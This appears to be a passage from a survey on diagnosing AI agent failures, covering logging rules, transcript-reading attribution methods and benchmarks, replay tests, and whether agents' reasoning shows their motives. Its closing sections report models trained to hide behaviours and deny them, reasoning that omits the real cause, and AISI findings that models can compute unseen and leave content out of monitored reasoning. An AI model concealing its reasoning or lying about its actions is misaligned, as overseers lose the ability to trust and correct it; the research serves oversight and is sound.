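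*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override both provisions. Six months is much longer than Anthropic's 30-day default in 2025, but a sparse log kept that long still isn't a complete transcript.

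Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk already have a related duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which called for a root cause analysis and the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a developer that kept few records might comply by giving a short account.

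A draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, 2025), may provide more detailed guidance. It makes risk the basis for deciding what to log. Under its traceability clause, timestamps are recommended but not required, and log entries should follow the order of events where technically feasible. Logging can also include checks for tampering. According to the draft, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". This is a problem for an investigator, who can't go back and record an input that nobody thought would matter.

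The draft European standard EN 18229-1 refers to the ISO/IEC document and should eventually support compliance with the AI Act, according to the German technology association VDE. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither standard was final.

Even a thorough technical log might miss failures that arise between people and agents. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work of this kind, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. If the refund agent had promised that a colleague would call and nobody did, even a complete transcript might not show whether any colleague had received the request.

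## Finding the failing step by reading the transcript

Zhang and colleagues' experts needed about 27 minutes for each failed run, which is too slow for a company whose agents fail thousands of times a week. Most researchers who study failure attribution therefore give the transcript to a second language model and ask it to name the component at fault and the decisive step. They usually call this model a judge, but "reader" describes its job better. The reader works only from the text, so if it concludes that opening the current policy at step 2 would have saved the refund, that is a prediction that nobody has tested by rerunning the agent.

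### Four ways of reading

The simplest method is to give the model the whole transcript at once, which takes only one call. In the refund case, the model can then connect the $120 payment at the end with the policy the agent opened at step 2. In a long transcript, though, the detail that matters may be a few words among many thousands.

A reader can also go through the transcript one step at a time. After each step it judges whether the decisive mistake has just happened, and it stops at the first yes and gives that step as its answer. This makes it consider each step, but it can't use later steps as evidence, and false alarms add up. A reader that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has only a 38% chance of reaching step 20.

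In a binary search, the reader decides which half of the run contains the mistake, drops the other half and repeats the process on what remains. A run of 64 steps takes six decisions. But the reader never returns to a dropped half, so all six decisions must be right to find the mistake. If each has a 90% chance of being right, that happens only about 53% of the time.

In the fourth method, the reader is an agent that looks up steps as it needs them, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with incomplete records. The reader in *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) has up to 20 turns to reach an answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), the reader can also execute code and run tests in an isolated environment, but it was used for a different question, whether the agent had failed or the task itself was defective. On software tasks, the best version agreed with human annotators nearly as well as they agreed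 with one another (a kappa of 0.83 against 0.93). Weaker models judged the task defective too often and produced plausible defences of the agent.

### How DeFA connects the steps

An error and its visible result can lie many steps apart, and a reader that scans for anything wrong may settle on the result. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, make the reader work out how the steps depend on one another before it chooses. Their method has six stages:

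1. A language model shortens very long steps and works out how this particular system passes messages, for example that a result follows each tool request. A simple program uses those rules to link requests with results, and assignments with the work that carried them out.
2. The program cuts a long run into segments, keeping linked steps together where it can. From here on, the model reads one segment in full, alongside summaries of all the others.
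3. The model adds a link wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one, such as a number that goes into a calculation. All these links together form the event dependency graph.
4. The model goes through every step and lists those that may have broken the task's requirements, with its reasons.
5. It traces each suspect back to its sources and forward to what later steps did with it: whether they adopted the error, made it worse or corrected it. The result is the failure propagation graph, which can include steps that the model did not suspect at first.
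6. In a final call, the model compares the suspects. It considers whether the agent could have acted correctly at each point, and whether the run would then have succeeded.

In one Who&When run, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. A web-browsing agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant compared the rankings at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of the correct six. DeFA linked the three steps and compared the assistant's work with the table. The table had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the assistant had included *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. DeFA and the human annotators both identified step 16 as the failing step. The error isn't visible from step 16 alone, so the reader needs the link to step 12.

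### Scores on Who&When

Who&When remains the usual test for such methods. Its 184 failed runs come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two public collections of tasks that require web browsing, coding and reading files. An algorithm assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps. People designed the teams in the other 58, which average 29 or 52 steps, depending on how researchers count. In 2025, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tried identified the right component in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

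Newer models do considerably better when simply asked. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* gives these scores from October 2026:

| Reader | Short runs: component | Short runs: step | Long runs: component | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
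| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |

The study doesn't state how many runs these percentages cover, but each matches a whole number of runs out of 63 or 28, about half of each set. The other half was probably used to train the probes and choose the settings for "grafting", two techniques in the same study that use a model's internal states. If the totals are 63 and 28, Opus 5 found the right step in 32 of the short runs and 10 of the long ones, with 95% ranges of roughly 39% to 63% and 21% to 54%. GPT-5.6 Terra's lead over Opus 5 on the short runs is only one run, as is Opus 4.8's lead on the long ones, so the table isn't enough to rank the best models. It does show progress since 2025, though differences in prompts and test runs make the amount uncertain.

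Deng and colleagues compared reading methods on all 184 runs, using the same model, GLM-5.2, for each. One method, AgentRx, checks a run against a set of constraints and passes the violations to a reader. Another, ErrorProbe, works backward from the visible symptoms.

| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
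| Binary search | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx | 38.6% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| ErrorProbe | 43.5% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA's advantage is almost entirely in picking the exact step. Reading the whole run at once was off by exactly one step more often than it was right, but it nearly matched DeFA when any answer within three steps counted as correct. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it beat DeFA on that looser measure, 72.8% to 69.0%. The measure is generous, since three steps either way can cover seven steps of a nine-step run. Still, the extra structure may add little for an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, while a program that repairs whichever step it is given needs the exact one.

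The links between steps seem to account for much of DeFA's gain. When Deng and colleagues removed the propagation links from the final decision but kept the same suspects and text, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The list of suspects also limits the method. In 16.8% of runs, the list did not include the labelled step, so the final decision could not have been correct.

### Failures made to order

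All these scores depend on annotators who were often unsure. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by causing the failures themselves. They took successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to a chosen step, introduced an error there and let the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs based on 26 benchmarks, some of which involve images or video. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that the error comes from an extra instruction added to the agent's prompt at that one step.

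The labels are therefore much more reliable than an annotator's opinion. The researchers know where they inserted the error and that the run had succeeded from the same point without it. But they don't know whether that step was the turning point under every definition. Suppose they made the refund agent open the outdated policy at step 2. Half of those runs would still succeed, because the checker would ask about the version. The dataset keeps only failures, so it would contain only the runs in which the checker missed the error, and would label them all "step 2". Under the largest-drop definition, the answer would be step 4. The agent also generates the rest of the run anew after the inserted error, so the run may occasionally fail for an unrelated reason.

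The dataset's 12,326 failures can't be counted as independent tests, because several may start from the same successful run. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the dataset out partly because its documentation doesn't identify which failures share a starting point.

Readers find these errors much more easily. When GLM-5.2 read the whole run at once, it named the right step in 69.7% of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. DeFA reached 80.3% on the same Who&When Pro runs. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Clearer labels and more easily spotted errors may each explain part of the difference.

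Xu and Gao tested whether the planted errors can be detected without comparing steps. They trained a simple classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. In one run of ALFAgent, a system in Who&When Pro that plays a text-based game, the agent declares a book ready to put away although an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there. Catching this ought to require comparing the two steps. But the classifier found the planted error in all 311 ALFAgent runs from the reasoning at single steps, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8% when given the whole run. On smolagents, the only other text system in the dataset that records reasoning, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs. It relied most on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now".

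ALFAgent's runs had a second giveaway. In 310 of the 311, the written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, a side effect of how the run resumed. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and these scored almost 100%. When they filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were only prompted, fell by no more than 9. The giveaway therefore mainly affects models trained on such data.

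Natural failures don't seem to have the same distinctive wording. Xu and Gao also used AFTraj, a test set with 108 planted failures and 55 natural ones. A word classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% overall, but the classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The two kinds of failure came largely from different tasks, which could explain some of this; every coding failure, for instance, was planted. Among tool-using tasks alone, the gap between the classifier's scores on planted and natural errors shrank to 12.5 points, which could be chance. The result was clearer in a larger experiment with 468 failures on such tasks, where using a step's words worked better than using its position and format for planted errors (64.2% against 44.6%) but not for natural ones (58.1% against 63.1%).

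### Naming the last step without reading anything

A reader's score also has to beat guessing. Naagarajan and Streif tried a rule that always names the last step of a run as the failing one. On three of their sets of customer-service failures, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any transcript-reading method they tested.

The rule does well because most of these failures were omissions, which the researchers label at the step where the agent gave up, at or near the end of the run. Some runs were also so short that the rule was almost certain to be right. In one set, 14 of the 34 failures consisted of a single action.

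Naagarajan and Streif then turned to 38 failures in which replay had confirmed a decisive step. The labels now fell near the middle of the run on average, and the advantage disappeared. The best choice among always naming the first, middle or last step scored 44.2%, against 42.5% for picking a step at random. (Random guessing scores that high because many of these runs have only a few steps.)

The language models failed this test partly because they misunderstood the question. GPT-4o tended to look for an early root cause, and in 18 of 32 longer runs it chose one of the first two steps. Telling another model, Mistral Small, about the convention more than doubled its score on one set, to 85%, and raised it from 5% to 31% on a set with longer runs, without making any correct answer wrong. Most of its errors on the first set were therefore reasonable answers to a different question, but many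 of its errors on the second set remain unexplained. The last-step rule still scored higher on both sets.

Their remedy is to report how far a method improves on the best rule that ignores the text:

$$\text{lift} = \text{accuracy of the reader} - \text{accuracy of the best position rule}$$

Position is a weaker guide on Who&When, but it still matters. Always naming the second step is right in about 26.0% of the short runs, slightly more than the best result when the dataset came out (25.4%). Always naming the last step is right in 12.1% of the long runs, compared with 8.6% for the best original result. The early scores therefore gave little evidence that readers were locating errors at all.

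Later methods do better. Naagarajan and Streif checked ten published results, and six beat the rules of always picking the first, middle or last step by more than chance would explain. One of the six came from *AgenTracer* (2026), a small model trained on failures that its developers produced by replay and by planting errors. It scored 42.9% on the short runs, so its training must partly carry over to natural failures, but its 20.7% on the long runs was not clearly better than always picking the last step. If its test runs are typical, Opus 5 beats fixed rules on both sets, since the low ends of its ranges, 39% and 21%, are above the 26% and 13% achieved by always picking the best single step number.

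### From test sets to real incidents

Every run in a test set is known to have failed because of some step in it, but an investigator may not know whether a run failed or whether any of its steps was the cause. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs on a test of tool use and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A reader required to name a step would have blamed the agent in those 12 as well. An investigator should therefore let the reader answer "none of these", and check how often it does so when that is correct.

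Real runs also tend to contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif studied TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent runs in which people had marked every error they found. Four in five runs had more than one error, and the average was four per run. GPT-4o came within two steps of the error chosen as the label in 18% of the runs and never named it exactly. Some of its wrong answers may have pointed to other real errors. In and colleagues argue that models have a reputation for being bad at attribution largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. That is plausible for runs with several errors, but it can't explain every miss, because readers also miss steps on Who&When Pro, where the researchers know which error they planted.

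Long runs are a greater obstacle. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the labelled step in 45.8% of Who&When runs of 11 to 32 steps, but in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. It was still the best of the eight methods on the longest runs, where people most need help, but an investigator who relied on its answer there would usually start with the wrong step.

A diagnosis can still be useful without being exactly right. Deng and colleagues used DeFA to analyse an agent's failures on 100 spreadsheet tasks, then had an existing system turn the results into written advice for the agent. On 100 new tasks, the agent succeeded 6 to 15 percentage points more often with this advice than with advice based on the system's own analysis of the failures. This test doesn't depend on anyone's labels, but it only measures whether advice drawn from many failures helps on average. An investigator usually has one failure to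 explain, and would need some way to check the reader's answer for that run.

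## Testing a suspected cause by running the agent again

Replay can provide that check if the investigator changes one thing before letting the agent continue. To test whether the outdated policy caused the overpayment, the shop would:

1. Restore the order record, the document store and the agent's messages to their state after step 1.
2. Open the current policy in place of the outdated one.
3. Let the same agent, with the same model and settings, choose every later step itself.
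4. Do this several times and count how often the customer gets $60.
5. Do the same again with the agent's original action, opening the outdated policy, left in place.

The runs in the last item are placebo replays, which show how often the agent recovers without the correction. Under the success rates assumed earlier, the agent always issues the right refund after opening the current policy, but it also does so in half of the runs where it opens the outdated one. The correction therefore raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, not 100.

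### Scoring a repair against a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned this comparison into a score called causal repair. Suppose the agent continues *k* times after the proposed change and *k* times after its original action. If $S_{\text{change}}$ and $S_{\text{placebo}}$ are the numbers of successes:

$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{S_{\text{change}} - S_{\text{placebo}}}{k}$$

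Canale and Soulis use five continuations of each kind. In one failed run, an agent that had to compensate a retailer's customer for late deliveries sent an email that lacked required content. Two of the models that diagnosed the failure proposed a new email at step 43. The agent succeeded in 4 of 5 continuations with the new email and in 1 of 5 with the original, so causal repair is 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.60, or +60 points.

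With only ten continuations, the difference in success rate could be due to chance. Its 95% range is roughly 0 to +83 percentage points. If the new email had no effect, the five successes would still be split at least this unevenly between the two groups about one time in five.

Thirteen models diagnosed this run, and their proposals had very different results:

| Proposed change | Models | Success after the change | Success in the placebo | Causal repair |
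|---|---|---|---|---|
| New email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| New email at step 43, worded differently | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change the amount of a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The placebo must start at the same step as the repair, because the chance of recovery changes during a run. At step 42 the agent had issued a correct refund, and its next step was to write the email. Three of the five placebo replays from there succeeded, so the agent often wrote an adequate email when it got another try. The model that intervened at step 42 replaced the correct refund amount with a wrong one, and none of the continuations recovered.

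Failed agents recover without a fix often enough to mislead someone testing a suspected cause. In an experiment with 55 failed runs, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) found that rerunning the agent from a checkpoint recovered 16%. Adding an instruction to re-check the work recovered 36%, so the instruction accounts for only 20 percentage points. A success from rerunning the whole task is even harder to interpret. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) warns that the new run may succeed by taking a different course, which doesn't show that anyone corrected the original fault.

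### How often models find a repair that works

Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office in which agents pay compensation, apply product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps such as outdated policies and customers who share a name. A program compares the final records with the correct ones, down to the cent, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the transcript.

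Small models made 792 first attempts at these tasks. After setting aside technical faults and runs that reached the step limit, the researchers had 124 failures. They let the same agent try each of those tasks twice more and kept the 78 cases in which it failed at least once more. They then replayed the agent's own action at its first irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, and dropped any case in which the agent recovered in more than one of five continuations. That left 62 systematic failures, averaging 66 steps.

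The selection makes it easier to measure a repair's effect, because these agents rarely recovered on their own from the first irreversible step (3.5% of the time on average). It also removed half of the original failures, including many that were probably due to bad luck, so the results are weak evidence about those. Even among the 62, replays of the agents' own actions from randomly chosen steps succeeded 27.7% of the time. Many of those steps probably came early enough for the agent to look up what it had missed.

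Each of the 13 diagnosing models received the complete record of a failed run and was told that the run had failed. The model then had to name one step and one replacement action. The software discarded explanatory text attached to the action and shortened other text to keep a strong model from passing the agent a plan for the rest of the task.

Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, +51.3 points (95% range +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. But none of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Settings also affected the ranking. The four Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and Haiku's score rose to +47.4 when the researchers raised its effort to the maximum and gave it more room to answer. The results suggest that current models can often find a working repair for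 failures of this kind, but they don't establish which model is best.

A model's diagnosis of a single failure can also vary between runs, even when its average score is stable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, its average score changed little, from +37.1 to +33.5. But it chose the same step in only 74% of the failures, and its scores on individual failures differed by 21 points on average. Someone with one incident to explain should therefore collect several diagnoses and test each of them.

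Five of the failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation. Some runs contain several independent mistakes, and one action may not be able to undo them all. In the 13 runs whose final records had at least three kinds of error, the models' average repair was +13.4 points, compared with +73.5 in runs where an email was missing or incomplete and a refund was missing. An unsuccessful repair doesn't rule out the step as a cause. The proposed action may have been poor, or a second error, like the wrong delivery date in the earlier version of the refund, may have been enough to cause the failure by itself.

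The experiment also indicates that picking the step others would pick is a different skill from finding a change that works, which matters because most attribution studies rely on human labels. In 87% of the failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models most often chose. That was the highest rate of any model, but GPT-6 Astra came eighth in causal repair. Across all 13 models, the rankings for agreement and causal repair were only loosely related (a rank correlation of 0.43). Choosing a step by its position didn't work well here either: forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

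### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis gave the same failures to models acting as live supervisors. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor received the run so far and could replace the pending action, but only once per run. They didn't tell the supervisor whether the run would fail, and they mixed in 25 runs that were heading for success.

Four models were tested both at diagnosing the 62 failures afterwards and at supervising the same cases live. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 at diagnosis and +30.6 at supervision, a drop of 14.5 points (95% range 5 to 23). The other three showed no clear difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. It had the lowest score of the five supervisors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, was statistically indistinguishable from the best supervisor.

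In 90% of its later diagnoses, GPT-6.1 Sol named a step at which it could also have intervened live, so fewer opportunities to act don't explain the drop. When supervising live, it tended to intervene too early. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as an order or a document, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. With the whole run available, GPT-6.1 Sol could place the correction at the mistake. An investigator who quickly finds the step that caused a finished run to fail therefore can't assume that someone watching the run live would have caught it.

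### A repair that works may not be the original cause

Causal repair measures whether changing one step makes the run succeed, not whether the failure began at that step. In the refund example, opening the current policy at step 2 scores +50 points. Changing the payment at step 6 from $120 to $60 scores +100 points, because the placebo never succeeds once the wrong amount has been sent. By this measure, the payment is the best place to intervene, even though the payment service only carried out an instruction.

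Canale and Soulis make the same point about an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the amount are both valid answers under their score. In their results, diagnoses that chose the final step succeeded 90% of the time, mostly on runs that were missing only one action at the end. They argue that the score is right for an operator who needs a correction that works, but accept that studying why agents fail also requires attribution labels. *Repair or Resample?* similarly concludes that a visible symptom can guide a good repair without identifying a unique root cause.

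Placebo replays from several steps can narrow the search, since they show where recovery became unlikely. Shen and colleagues used them to find where the chance of recovery dropped most in their coding runs. But no set of such replays shows what the agent knew. In the version of the refund where the agent knowingly used the old policy, paying $60 at step 6 would also have made the run succeed.

### What other methods change

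The investigator's change determines what the replay can show. Replacing an action tests whether that decision caused the failure, while adding advice also tests whether the agent can use it.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edit the plan of a coordinator in a team of agents, or its instructions to another agent, then resume the run from a saved checkpoint three times. They divide long runs into separate attempts, each with its own plan, because each attempt may fail for its own reason. This also led them to doubt many existing labels. In 29 of the Who&When runs, they judged 14 labels uncertain, and in seven of those they saw no clear error at the marked step.

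A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It counts as refuted if the agent follows the new instruction in at least two continuations but makes little or no progress. On tasks from Who&When, 27 of 171 tests validated the diagnosis, 31 refuted it and 105 were inconclusive, usually because the agent didn't or couldn't follow the new instruction. On an easier set of tasks, 22 of 63 tests validated the diagnosis, 15 refuted it and 18 were inconclusive. The remaining tests in both sets showed partial progress. In one inconclusive case, the browsing agent was instructed to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for that. After the researchers added one and improved the handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive cases became solvable.

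DoVer has no placebo, and it collected its failures from a single first attempt at each task. An agent that recovers unaided 30% of the time would pass the two-out-of-three test about 22% of the time. The inconclusive category is a strength, though, because it separates a wrong diagnosis from a test that was not actually carried out.

CausalFlow, by Bonagiri and colleagues, tries three replacements for each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. This rule is generous, because three attempts that each have a 20% chance of succeeding by luck will produce at least one success 49% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but some of these were never executed, because no program could run the later steps and a language model predicted the outcome instead. This applies to the 181 repairs on web-search tasks and perhaps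 to another 173 on arithmetic, where the paper's descriptions conflict. The model that wrote the repairs was also given the correct answer. When the answer was withheld, results fell by 21 points on one of the web-search tests and 6 on the other.

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* offers a wider choice of changes, which include forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the earlier messages and switching to another model. The basic test makes none of these changes and lets the agent decide again at the same step. This shows how much the outcome varies with that decision, and nobody has to invent a better one. But the agent also redoes every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which trying again still helps.

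REFLECT, a method that Lin, Wang and colleagues published in 2026, inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation and reruns the agent from there. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, REFLECT also tests placebo messages and messages at the wrong step. These controls help separate the effect of the specific correction from the effect of any interruption. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that if the original error also changed the outside world, the corrected history no longer matches the state of the outside world. For example, the edited messages could show a $60 refund while the accounts show $120.

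Conversations allow a simpler test. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced one of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and then replayed the user's recorded messages. They tried this on 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. Replacing a single reply improved the result in 151 of them, and in 100 of those, there was more than one reply whose replacement helped. This is evidence against a single turning point, although the researchers had chosen conversations that went badly. When they repeated 60 of the largest effects with the temperature at 0, only 43 kept the same direction in all three runs, so even a large effect from a single replay needs to be checked with more replays.

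### Why a rerun may differ from the original run

Part of the variation comes from the model. A hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. Shah attributes this to tiny rounding differences that depend on how the provider groups requests for processing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent three identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, the replies to all 34 calls matched. In *The Replay Gap* (2026), researchers restarted agent runs early on without changing anything, and the agent's first action was different in 35.2% of cases in one set-up and 5.6% in another.

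Repeated continuations can average out this kind of variation if the placebo replays face the same conditions, but they can't correct a restoration that is wrong in the same way every time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

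The researchers saved the environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. In all 24 cases, the copies had matching digital fingerprints of their contents and behaved identically to one another. But they differed from the live run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail, so each copy started the sequence again from the beginning, while the live run was already partway through it. Once the researchers restored the position as well, the copies matched the live run in all 24 cases.

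Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem. Comparing final results would not have revealed it either, because the program kept retrying until the tools worked, and the final grade never changed. No one has measured whether such errors alter the behaviour of real agents. The errors could still undermine a test with five continuations, since all five might encounter the same sequence of tool failures and so provide less evidence than five independent runs would.

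Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a replay certificate, which states how often a restored run agrees with a separately executed reference run when nobody has changed anything. An investigator needs exact replay to say what would have happened in one particular run, but comparing success rates only requires restored runs to behave like live ones on average, within a margin fixed in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer, REFLECT and *Causal Agent Replay*.

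Before each intervention, ReplayRCA repeats every recorded action and checks that every result matches the record byte for byte. Its simulated tools also involve no randomness, so there is little room for undetected errors, but few real systems are that simple.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, used a more complicated environment, AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps for messages, payments and music. They had records of 71 failed runs from it, and they reran the agent's recorded code without a language model, checking the printed output, the database changes and the result of the task's tests.

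| What had to match | Recorded settings | Random numbers reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Output, databases and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Resetting the random numbers made 26 more runs match fully, but only four more when the comparison left out printed output. Most of the mismatches were only in the text about when a login would expire. Counting all of those as failed replays would be wrong, but ignoring the text would be risky because a live agent might react to it.

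Even a full match can miss a difference that matters later. In one case, both reconstructions passed all three checks, but after the same logout command a login credential stayed valid in one and not in the other. The next request to change a playlist succeeded only where the credential was still valid. A repair that needed that credential could therefore appear to fail for a reason unrelated to the diagnosis. Liu and Lu didn't measure how often this would affect real repairs, and they studied one old version of one environment.

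### Models and events that cannot be restored

Replay also requires access to the same agent. Canale and Soulis point out that companies can change hosted models, while anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using the same version. Two-thirds of the failures they studied came from open-weight agents. If a provider has retired the model behind an incident, outsiders can't run the same agent again, though the provider may be able to if it kept the weights.

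Rerunning the agent with a newer model can't establish why the retired model failed, because the two models may act differently in the same situation. In *The Replay Gap*, switching models early in a run changed the next action in about three-quarters of cases, far more often than restarting without a switch did. Such a replay can show whether the newer model would make the same mistake, which is useful to know before deploying it.

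Actions in the outside world are harder still to undo. Restoring the shop's records doesn't bring back the $120, and every replay connected to the real payment service would send more money. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and exclude real side effects. The shop would also need a test copy of the payment service, and the results would depend on how closely the copy matched the real service. Recorded tool results can replace live ones only until the agent makes a request that isn't in the log, which is likely if a correction changes what the agent does.

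The necessary records may not exist either. Ma and colleagues couldn't replay the published Who&When failures because the logs contained the agents' messages but not enough of the surrounding state. They had to rerun the tasks to collect new failures with checkpoints at each step, and adding checkpoints to an existing system took considerable engineering. An operator can replay an incident only if the system was already saving that state when the incident began.

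Rerunning an agent can't return the people it dealt with to an earlier state. Li and colleagues kept every user message as it was, so their results don't show how a person would have responded to a different reply. If the refund agent had offered $60, the customer might have accepted it, argued, or produced a message from the shop promising a full refund, and replaying the original messages wouldn't show which.

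## What the agent's reasoning and explanations reveal about its motives

Suppose the refund agent found both policies, and replay has confirmed that following the current one leads to the right payment. The shop still doesn't know whether the agent misread the policies or knowingly chose the more convenient one. The most direct evidence is what the agent wrote about its decision, at the time or when someone asked later.

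### Three kinds of testimony

Reasoning written before an action becomes part of the model's input for everything that follows, so it can influence the decision, unlike an explanation written afterward. But a model can also process information without writing it down, so the written reasoning may omit the consideration that mattered most.

An investigator can also continue the same conversation and ask, "Why did you use the old policy?" The model processes the transcript again to answer, which recreates many of the internal states behind the original decision. Its answer could in principle draw on those states, or it could be the explanation that any reader of the transcript would give, and the investigator can't tell which from the wording. If the scaffold has dropped the original reasoning, the model has less evidence than an investigator who kept a copy.

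A fresh copy of the model has the same training but no record of the run, so it can help establish what the model is able to recognise, but not why the original agent acted as it did. If the shop describes the case to a fresh copy 50 times and it always picks the current policy, the original agent is less likely to have failed because it didn't know the rule. It may still have failed to apply the rule during the task.

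Training can make any of these answers unreliable. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked directly. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence of innocence, though these models don't show how often ordinary ones conceal things.

Self-reports can also be informative. In *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, researchers made GPT-4.1 models broadly harmful by training them on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained them back towards their original behaviour. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with the measured harmfulness of their output (rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.90). The paper leaves open whether the models were introspecting or had learned a self-description along with the bad behaviour. Either way,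 a general self-rating doesn't explain why a model took a particular action.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reason

In 2025, researchers often tested written reasoning by giving a model the same question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning often didn't mention it, and so left out something that mattered. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) varied whether the prompt contained the final answer to a reasoning task. Performance depended mainly on whether the answer was there, and models that had it could write coherent reasoning leading up to it. The paper concluded that such reasoning may often be a rationalisation of an answer the model already has, though the tests mostly used one text-only set of problems.

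More recent work measures how much a model could leave out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

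One of AISI's tests used maths problems that models had to solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that take such a student up to about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In another test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

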